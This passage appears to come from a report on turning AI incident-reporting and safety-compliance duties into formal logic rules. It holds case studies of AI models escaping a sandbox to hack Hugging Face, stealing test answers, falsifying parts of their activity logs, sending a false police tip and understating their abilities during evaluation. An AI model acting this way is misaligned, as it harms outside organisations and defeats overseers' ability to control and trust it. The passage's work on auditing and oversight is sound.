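The second row comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, covers systemic risk, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would need it. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the chapter's reporting rules. After the first report, the company sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days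 after that. The two-day limit also applies if the company reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

The two-day and five-day reporting limits come from the EU's code of practice. Article 55 of the AI Act contains no number of days, although the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes the limits to the Act. Providers may show compliance with the Act without following the code (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A company that reported a cybersecurity breach on day six would miss the code's deadline without necessarily breaking the law, so anyone encoding these duties should write the code's deadline and the Act's requirement as separate rules.

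The New York trigger is the least certain entry in the table. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts the deadline at 72 hours "after determination", while Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that a reasonable belief is enough to start the clock. Both articles predate the amendments of March 2026, so an encoder should check the final text. Both states have a faster rule for emergencies. In New York, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

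The EU and the states also define incidents differently. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

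The states require more. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such risks involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
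3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone suffers harm.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

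Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as the start-up's recruitment tool, and the high-risk rules do not start to apply until December 2027. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, or in some cases to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives these limits:

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
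|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Death of a person | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |

These deadlines are outer limits. For most incidents, the provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A provider that establishes the cause on day 3 but reports on day 14 is late, even though it reported within 15 days. Providers may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

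The reporting periods can also start before the provider knows about an incident, because they run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. Suppose the bank notices on a Monday that the recruitment tool has been rejecting every applicant over 50, but doesn't tell the start-up until Friday. If the period starts when the bank finds out, the start-up has lost four days before it hears of the problem, and it can't work out the deadline from its own log. If the bank can't reach the start-up, or gets no answer within 24 hours, the duty to report passes to the bank, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

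A checker also needs information about which other laws apply. Some providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, and under Article 73 they have to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Commission was required to issue guidance on these reporting rules by 2 August 2025, but it did not publish a draft for consultation until 26 September.

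### Encoding the Californian rule

California's 15-day duty fits the response pattern used for access requests. In MFOTL, it could be:

- (ONCE frontier(c)) AND discover(c, i) AND critical(i) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,15d] report(c, i)

In words, if a company that has trained a frontier model discovers a critical safety incident, it must report the incident within 15 days. Some of the predicates are in ordinary records already, some could be if the company chose to log them, and others depend on judgement:

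| Predicate | True when | Status |
|---|---|---|
| frontier(c) | Company c trains, or starts to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Loggable, from computing records |
| discover(c, i) | Company c discovers incident i | Judgement, although the company can log when staff first see evidence |
| critical(i) | Incident i fits one of the four categories | Judgement |
| report(c, i) | Company c reports incident i to the state | Logged, by both the company and the state |

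A program can also check whether the report contains every required item. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a safety incident, a short description and whether it was associated with internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York requires the same four items. A person still has to judge whether the description is accurate.

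Now suppose that a developer's log for July 2028 has four entries:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 July | The incident happens |
| 10 July | Staff see evidence of it |
| 12 July | The company classifies it as a critical safety incident |
| 26 July | The company reports it to the state |

The result depends on which entry starts the clock:

| Clock starts with | Deadline | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
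| The incident | 16 July | 25 days | Violation |
| The evidence | 25 July | 16 days | Violation, by one day |
| The classification | 27 July | 14 days | Pass |

Sources differ on when California's 15-day deadline starts. A California Assembly committee's analysis gives it as 15 days "of the incident", while KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* counts from discovery. The committee was probably writing loosely. If the staff had seen the evidence only on 20 July, a deadline counted from the incident would have passed four days before anyone knew there was something to report.

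The deadline could still start either when the engineer saw the evidence or when the company classified the incident. The company could argue that an engineer saw only some odd entries on 10 July, and that nobody discovered a critical safety incident until someone understood what they meant. This argument has some merit because the law refers to discovering an incident, not a symptom of one. But if discovery always required an official classification, the company would decide when its own deadline starts. A court would probably ask when a competent developer would have understood the evidence, and no log entry can settle that.

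An auditor can reduce the number of cases that need a lawyer by running all three versions of the rule. A report sent by 16 July would pass all three and one sent after 27 July would fail all three, so a lawyer needs to consider only reports sent in between. The same log would fail New York's rule even if the 72 hours were counted from the classification on 12 July, because they would end on 15 July.

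The formula can wrongly pass a late report, and this error is easy to miss. MonPoly tests critical(i) at the entry where the company discovers the incident. If that entry is dated 10 July but the log records the classification on 12 July, critical(i) is false on 10 July, so the rule doesn't apply and the program passes the case however late the report is. To prevent this, the auditor has to attach the final classification to the 10 July entry before running the check.

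EU law extends a period of days that would end on a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday to the end of the next working day, and California has a similar rule. 25 July is a Tuesday in 2028 but was a Saturday in 2026, so a company that discovered an incident on 10 July 2026 had until Monday the 27th to report it. A report on the 26th would have been on time, but MonPoly would flag it as a violation because EVENTUALLY[0,15d] doesn't adjust for weekends or holidays. Checking New York's limit requires clock times as well as dates, because if a company determines on 1 March that an incident occurred and reports it on 4 March, the delay could be anything from 48 to 96 hours.

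The code's follow-up reports are easier to check than the first one, because the first report starts the clock and everyone knows its date:

- (report(i) OR update(i)) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY(0,28d] (update(i) OR resolved(i))

The round bracket before the 0 excludes the entry itself. With a square bracket, every update would count as its own successor, and a company that sent one update and then stopped would pass.

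### Incidents that nobody investigates

If the engineer who saw the evidence on 10 July had closed the ticket as a false alarm, the log would contain no discovery or classification. The rule's conditions would never be met, so MonPoly would never report a violation.

Counting the reporting deadline from the date of classification can even reward companies for being slow. Suppose Company A classifies an incident on the day its staff see the evidence and reports it 16 days later. It violates the rule. Company B complies even though it leaves the same evidence in a queue for 80 days before classifying the incident, then takes another 10 days to report it. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that companies have a reason to assess risks less carefully, or not at all, if a reporting duty arises only from a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment.

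New York's "reasonable belief" trigger would help with Company B, provided that somebody judged when the belief became reasonable. A company can also set itself a deadline for looking:

- alert(a) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,3d] reviewed(a)

Both predicates are loggable, so a program can check this rule without anyone's judgement. The check would have caught Company B after three days. The reporting laws don't contain such a rule, but a large developer in New York that put it in its published safety framework would have to follow it.

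Records made by outsiders are another safeguard, because the developer did not choose the dates in them. The EU code requires companies to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a way to report incidents. Members of the public can also use California's reporting mechanism. An auditor could compare these records with the developer's log and ask about any incident missing from the log.

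The developer's log also has to exist before the company learns of an incident. The code's introduction warns that information about an incident is often dispersed and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company becomes aware of it. It adds that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to avoid keeping records.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

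The intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a real test of these definitions. Several organisations learned of it at different times:

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face takes place; Hugging Face detects it and stops it |
| Some days later | OpenAI learns from Hugging Face that its agents were responsible, by its own account |
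| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models carried it out |
| 10 August | A state official tells legislators that SB 53 did not require a report |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a report on the incident |

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, gives the date of the attack. The San Francisco news site Mission Local is the source for the irregular activity in May. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's account of this gives no date.

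Whether OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline again depends on the starting point. Its announcement came 10 days after the attack but at least 51 days after the activity in May, which may have been part of this incident or of an earlier one with its own deadline. The independent investigators could not settle the question because OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly given what it knew and when it knew it.

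California found that no duty applied. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had been hurt, which ruled out the categories that require injury or catastrophic harm. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, went through the remaining category, deception of the developer, and found every part of it uncertain:

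| Requirement | Reason to think the hack met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer | The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers | They may have been using every available means without trying to hide it |
| It was outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | OpenAI designed the test for an isolated environment and did not plan an attack on a real company | It happened during a test of hacking ability |
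| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents showed that they could carry out an attack on their own | The damage was far below the catastrophes that the law describes |

KQED reads the second requirement differently, saying that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems closer to the law's wording, because the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. The third requirement is the hardest to meet on any reading.

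More evidence on the first requirement emerged after Snow spoke. According to Mission Local, an independent report in late August found that parts of the agents' activity logs were false. This strengthens the case that deception occurred. It also shows that checking compliance from such logs is risky, since the system under investigation may have written some of the entries. The state did not change its position, and a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

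Arnold and Llerena object that applying the law's definition requires information that a report is meant to provide. Nobody can tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk without detailed information, so a company applying the definition in good faith could decide not to report because it knew too little.

In the EU, Article 55 already applied at the time of the attack, but the Commission could not enforce it until three weeks later. If the hack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, a report to the AI Office on 21 July would have been on time only if OpenAI became aware on 16 July or later. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, instead classifies the hack as disruption of critical infrastructure. The code allows two days for that category, so OpenAI would have had to become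 aware on 19 July or later. The entry contains AI-generated text and does not represent the OECD's official view, but a developer that used a language model to classify its incidents could get the same result.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed it publicly on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

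The police had received the tip in July, but it was marked as spam and they could not have known that a model had sent it. Anthropic had run the model but did not notice what it had done. A deadline that starts at discovery would have allowed this delay, whatever its length, if Anthropic reported promptly once it knew.

Nobody appears to have found that Anthropic had a legal duty to report the tip, and it is hard to see which duty would have applied. The tip injured no one, and the states' deception category covers a model that deceives its developer, whereas this one misled the police. The EU duty would have applied only if the tip had led to one of the results listed in Article 3. If detectives had believed the tip and arrested an innocent person, that might have qualified as a breach of fundamental rights, even though the model would have done the same thing. The predicate critical(i)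 can therefore depend on events that only another organisation has recorded and that the developer might never hear about.

On 12 November, several nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists the tip among the events in which models acted without human control.

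### California's suit against OpenAI

Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The introduction to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and not being transparent with regulators, but does not allege that it missed a deadline under SB 53. This is consistent with the state's earlier position that the hack was not reportable. A missed deadline could in principle have supported a claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices.

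The allegations about disclosure mostly concern what happened after the attack. OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The attorney general's office served a subpoena on 30 September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

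OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. The spokesperson added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. If staff saw the signs and ignored them, a 15-day deadline that runs from discovery may have started in those weeks, but if they missed the signs, it had not. The attorney general can claim that safeguards were poor without establishing which happened, but an auditor checking the deadline would have to establish it.

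The gap between 80 incidents and 27 does not prove a breach of SB 53 either, because the law requires reports only for critical safety incidents, and to the state rather than the public. Determining whether OpenAI should have reported any of the others would require comparing each one with the four categories, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI has withheld the details needed to do so.

A broader definition might be easier to check. Arnold and Llerena propose that the states require brief reports on a wider range of incidents, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that have not yet caused harm. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A rule that required a report whenever an agent entered an outside company's system without permission would replace most of the judgement in critical(i)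 with a fact that logs can often show. It would also produce many more reports, and with dozens of incidents at a single company, the argument that such events are too rare to justify automation would be much weaker.

Little is known yet about how the existing duty works in practice. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. By 1 January 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

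## Training data, evaluations and risk mitigation

Apart from incident reporting, the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act have no time limit comparable to California's 15 days. They require developers of general-purpose models to keep certain documents and do certain work well, so a rule that gives a single verdict would hide most of what an auditor wants to know. For each duty, it is more useful to check separately whether the document exists or the work was done, whether this happened at the required time, and whether the result is adequate.

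| Duty | Does it exist? | Was it on time? | Is it adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, 53(1)(a) | A file with every required heading | Date of the file against date of release | Whether the contents are true and complete |
| Information for companies that build on the model, 53(1)(b) | A record of delivery | Whether it came before they built on the model | Whether it gives them "a good understanding" of the model's limits |
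| Copyright policy, 53(1)(c) | A policy document | Date of the policy against the first data collection | Whether the company's crawlers and filters follow it |
| Public summary of training content, 53(1)(d) | A public web page | Date of the page against date of release | Whether it is "sufficiently detailed" and true |
| Evaluation, 55(1)(a) | Test results | Date of the test against date of release | Whether the tests reflect "the state of the art" |
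| Risk assessment and mitigation, 55(1)(b) | An assessment and working safeguards | Whether the safeguards ran whenever the model did | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Security, 55(1)(d) | Access controls and security tests | Whether the controls ran without gaps | Whether they would stop a likely attacker |

A log can usually answer the first question and often the second, but it can answer only parts of the third.

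The articles set no dates. A developer becomes a provider only by bringing a model to market, so release is the natural deadline for the first version of each document. Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development, which suggests that the assessment should start earlier. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific about timing. Companies that sign it agree to complete a standard documentation form by release and, normally, to send the AI Office a report on the model's systemic risks before then. Article 53, as published on the European Commission's site, requires providers that do not follow the code to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", so a checker can't treat the code's dates as law for them.

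Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the minimum contents of the technical documentation, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin of the training data, the number of data points, the computation used and the energy consumed. Developers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation strategies and results. A program can check for these items, but the annex requires them only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a missing item isn't always a violation.

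A program can also check some entries against each other. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the model's documentation gave 4 × 10^24, which is below the Act's threshold for systemic risk, an auditor should ask why. The difference could have an innocent explanation, since many models use only some of their parameters for each token.

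### Records of training data

The annex requires a description of the training data as a whole, but checking that description would require records of individual items. Developers publish little about which of these records they keep, so the last column here is an estimate based on ordinary engineering practice.

| Record | What it could settle | Do developers usually keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source: address and date of collection | Whether a particular page was in the data | Yes for their own crawling, less often for data sets that others compiled |
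| Licence or contract | Whether the developer had permission | Yes for purchased data, unevenly for free data sets |
| Opt-out status on the day of collection | Whether the crawler respected the owner's wishes | Sometimes |
| Filtering: the rules and what they removed | Whether the developer took out illegal or unwanted material | The rules usually, the list of removed items less often |
| Version of the data used in each training run | Whether the other records describe the data this model learned from | Usually |

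The copyright duty in Article 53 shows why the opt-out record matters. A provider's policy must ensure that it identifies and complies with a "reservation of rights", by which copyright owners opt out of having their work mined for data. Companies that sign the code agree that their crawlers will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated visitors may not collect. For a site s, the rule could be:

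- collect(s) IMPLIES NOT (NOT withdraw(s) SINCE opt_out(s))

The crawler may collect from a site only if no opt-out is in force there. This rule is monitorable, and a crawler makes enough visits to justify automating the check. But if the crawler never recorded the opt-outs, MonPoly will treat them as nonexistent and pass every visit.

The wording of Article 53 also leaves open whether the rule should check for an opt-out when the data is collected or when training starts. If a crawler copies a newspaper's articles on 1 May, the newspaper opts out on 1 June, and training starts on 1 July, the developer passes a rule that checks at collection but fails one that checks at training. If another site reposted the articles without an opt-out, the crawler could collect them there without breaking either rule, because the log identifies sites, not authors.

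The public summary gives outsiders much less information than these records would. Under the Commission's template, a developer must list the top 10 percent of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content, and small companies face a lighter requirement. The owner of a small blog might not be able to tell from the summary whether the blog was in the data.

An outsider also can't confirm that the summary is true. If two developers used the same training data, except that one also used a collection of pirated books and left it out of its summary, the two summaries could match word for word. Someone might expose the omission by getting the model to reproduce long passages from the books, but a model that doesn't reproduce them may still have been trained on them.

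Outsiders can at least compare a developer's public documents with each other, but two documents that agree could both be wrong. CalMatters' page about SB 53 summarises an older Californian law that requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. If a developer names a source in its Californian documentation and omits it from its European documentation, the difference needs an explanation, although the two laws may not require the same detail.

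### A weak test before release

The rule that a developer must evaluate a model before release, and not modify it in between, was:

- release(m) IMPLIES (NOT modify(m) SINCE evaluate(m))

This invented log satisfies it:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 May | Staff evaluate model 7 on a cyberattack task: 10 attempts, no successes |
| 4 May | The company releases model 7 |

Ten failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't carry out an attack. If the model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, there is about a 60 percent chance that all ten will fail. With 100 attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 0.6 percent. The person encoding the legal duty as a formal rule can add a minimum number of attempts, but the developer could still choose a task much harder than a real attack, or test the model without the tools that an attacker would give it.

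Checks by people can have the same weakness. The activities that Buscemi and colleagues list for high-risk systems include examining whether anybody carried out adversarial testing. An assessor who did only that would accept a bad test as readily as a good one.

Tests can also be weak when no one is trying to cheat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in a February 2026 risk report that its models posed little risk of automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the models had become too capable for the available tests to measure their limits, so the finding about their capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's own research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. A log would still record this as an evaluation with a date and a result.

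Even a serious outside evaluation may not cover later versions of a model. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. They also appeared in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. Elsewhere, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early". If Anthropic trained the model further after that snapshot, the formula would be violated unless somebody evaluated the later version too. Whoever encodes the rule could exempt minor changes, but a person would have to decide which changes are minor.

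### "State of the art" as a moving standard

The text of Article 55 on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Standardisation conflicts to some extent with keeping up with the state of the art, because standards take time to agree on and the tests may be out of date for current models by the time they are finished.

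A checker therefore needs a list of accepted protocols with the dates on which each one was acceptable, and somebody has to maintain the list. It also needs a rule about which date counts. Let accepted(p) be true at an entry if experts regard protocol p as state of the art at that time:

| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accepted at the time of the test | release(m) IMPLIES EXISTS p. (NOT modify(m) SINCE (evaluate(m, p) AND accepted(p))) |
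| Accepted at the time of release | release(m) IMPLIES EXISTS p. (accepted(p) AND (NOT modify(m) SINCE evaluate(m, p))) |

A developer might test a model on 1 March and release it unchanged on 15 April, after researchers show on 1 April that the test protocol misses an important danger. The release would pass under the first reading and fail under the second. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the Act, because the developer could have repeated the test, but it would be harsh if the discovery came an hour before the release. Neither formula covers a model that has been on the market for two years, and Article 55 doesn't specify whether the provider must test such a model again when better methods appear.

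The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may understate its abilities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A protocol designed before models could do this may give a reassuring score only because the model understated its abilities. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes one way to look for this problem, an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating. An auditor can repeat that work only if the evaluation record includes the reasoning as well as the score.

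### Safeguards and security in operation

Logs could add most to checks on risk mitigation, because a developer may not apply a safeguard that its policy describes. Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's traffic for dangerous content. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and revised one of its assessments of chemical and biological risk as a result.

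A simple rule could detect gaps of this kind:

- answer(r) IMPLIES ONCE screened(r)

Each request must pass through a classifier before the model answers it. Both screening and answering can be logged, and with millions of requests a day, no auditor could check them by hand. The rule works only if the classifier writes its own log entry for each request. If another program marks requests as screened because the company's settings require screening, the log will repeat any mistake in those settings. The classifier must also be tested, because the rule can't establish that it recognises dangerous requests.

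Security is harder to check because an intruder would hide the most important events. A program can check that only authorised staff copied a model's weights and that nobody switched off the access controls. But if the log shows no unauthorised copying, the protection may have worked, or a thief may have deleted the entries. The code of practice makes "adequate" protection more concrete by having each company state which kinds of attacker its measures should stop. An auditor can then hire people with comparable skills and resources to attack the system, and log the result.

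### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's August report was public by 14 August and ran to 186 pages. A program could quickly confirm that it existed and when it appeared, but this would not establish that the report was adequate. One of its main conclusions was that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its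 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but judged that the report had understated the acceleration. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A program that tests whether 1.97 is at least 2 will correctly return "false", but that result summarizes the evidence poorly. When METR later measured the acceleration from benchmark scores, it got a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. A shortfall of 0.03 is meaningless with that much uncertainty, so "unknown" would have been a better verdict.

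The wording of the threshold also matters. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises Anthropic's policy as two conditions for crossing the threshold. The company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

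Because of the word "or", a clear expectation is enough even if the measurements are unclear, since "unknown or true" is true in three-valued logic. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations of future models. After that, the dispute over 1.97 didn't affect the verdict. It still bears on whether the August report was accurate, which a program can't determine from the report's date.

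### Following one's own safety framework

A threshold can have legal consequences if a developer writes it into the framework that it publishes under California's SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish and implement these frameworks and forbids false or misleading statements about following them, according to the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The same section requires them to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the state in writing. A checker therefore needs any such schedule as well as the statute to know when a summary is late.

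Little more than a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the accusation and OpenAI's denial. The framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project said a "high" rating for cybersecurity was enough to trigger this requirement and that OpenAI appeared not to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the high rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked.

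The two readings differ by one condition:

| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| Midas Project | (release(m) AND ONCE high_cyber(m)) IMPLIES ONCE safeguards(m) |
| OpenAI | (release(m) AND ONCE high_cyber(m) AND ONCE autonomous(m)) IMPLIES ONCE safeguards(m) |

If the model had the high rating and OpenAI had not put the safeguards in place, the verdicts are:

| Long-range autonomy | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
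|---|---|---|
| Absent | Violation | Pass |
| Unknown | Violation | Unknown |
| Present | Violation | Violation |

The top row shows the facts as OpenAI described them, and there the same log leads to opposite verdicts. But OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. An auditor who accepted OpenAI's reading but not its tests would therefore use the middle row.

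The cybersecurity rating is also less certain than it looks. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the release that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model the first to hit "high". OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as high without definitive evidence that it reached the threshold. So high_cyber(m) is true if it means that the company applied the rating. If it means that the model has the capability, its truth is unknown, and so is the verdict on the Midas Project's reading.

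OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. That point seems strong, because a company is hardly bound by a promise if it can decide on release day what the promise means. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but it is uncertain whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. An auditor should therefore save the text that was public just before each release and check the release against that version.

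Even if OpenAI broke its framework, it did not necessarily break the rule on misleading statements. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. An encoder therefore needs a separate rule for each duty. OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it complied. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

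### Creating the missing evidence

Developers could produce better evidence than a log entry marked only "evaluation complete", such as a signed record of the model version, protocol, number of attempts, available tools and every result. As with the signed records that Kainan and Hershman propose for coding agents, the signature would reveal later edits but not a false or incomplete entry.

Selective reporting would be the main danger. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30 percent chance of passing a test by luck each time it is run. A developer who runs the test five times and signs only the best result has an 83 percent chance of producing a genuine, signed pass. To prevent this, the developer could sign a plan that fixes the number of runs before testing begins, then account for every run. Records from the computing cluster would provide a second check, because they would show five evaluation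 jobs when the developer had signed only one result.

Computing records could also help auditors check training data. Before training starts, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of its list of data files. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the list, so an auditor who later sees the list can confirm that it is the original. If the list also includes a hash of each file, the auditor can confirm the files' contents. The hashes don't prove that the developer trained on those files and no others. Computing records could reveal a large amount of extra training, but a small set of pirated books might add too little computation to notice.

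Only the company knows some facts about a test, such as whether it trained the model on the test questions. For its evaluation of GPT-5, METR had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A checklist like this records who gave the answers and when, so someone can be held responsible if they turn out to be false.

Third-party access gives an outsider the chance to look, and the amount of access varies enormously. METR (2026) describes what it had for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, set out the terms of a much lighter review. The fullest access was for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026):

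| METR's work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Review of the misalignment section | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
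| Assessment of research acceleration | Internal data and interviews with researchers over 11 weeks, but no access to unreleased models | Redact non-public information; Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A log that recorded only "outside review complete" would have the same entry for all three. The redactions in the last one may have been reasonable, since Anthropic said they protected information that could speed up other developers. But METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Reviews don't always need that much redaction. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

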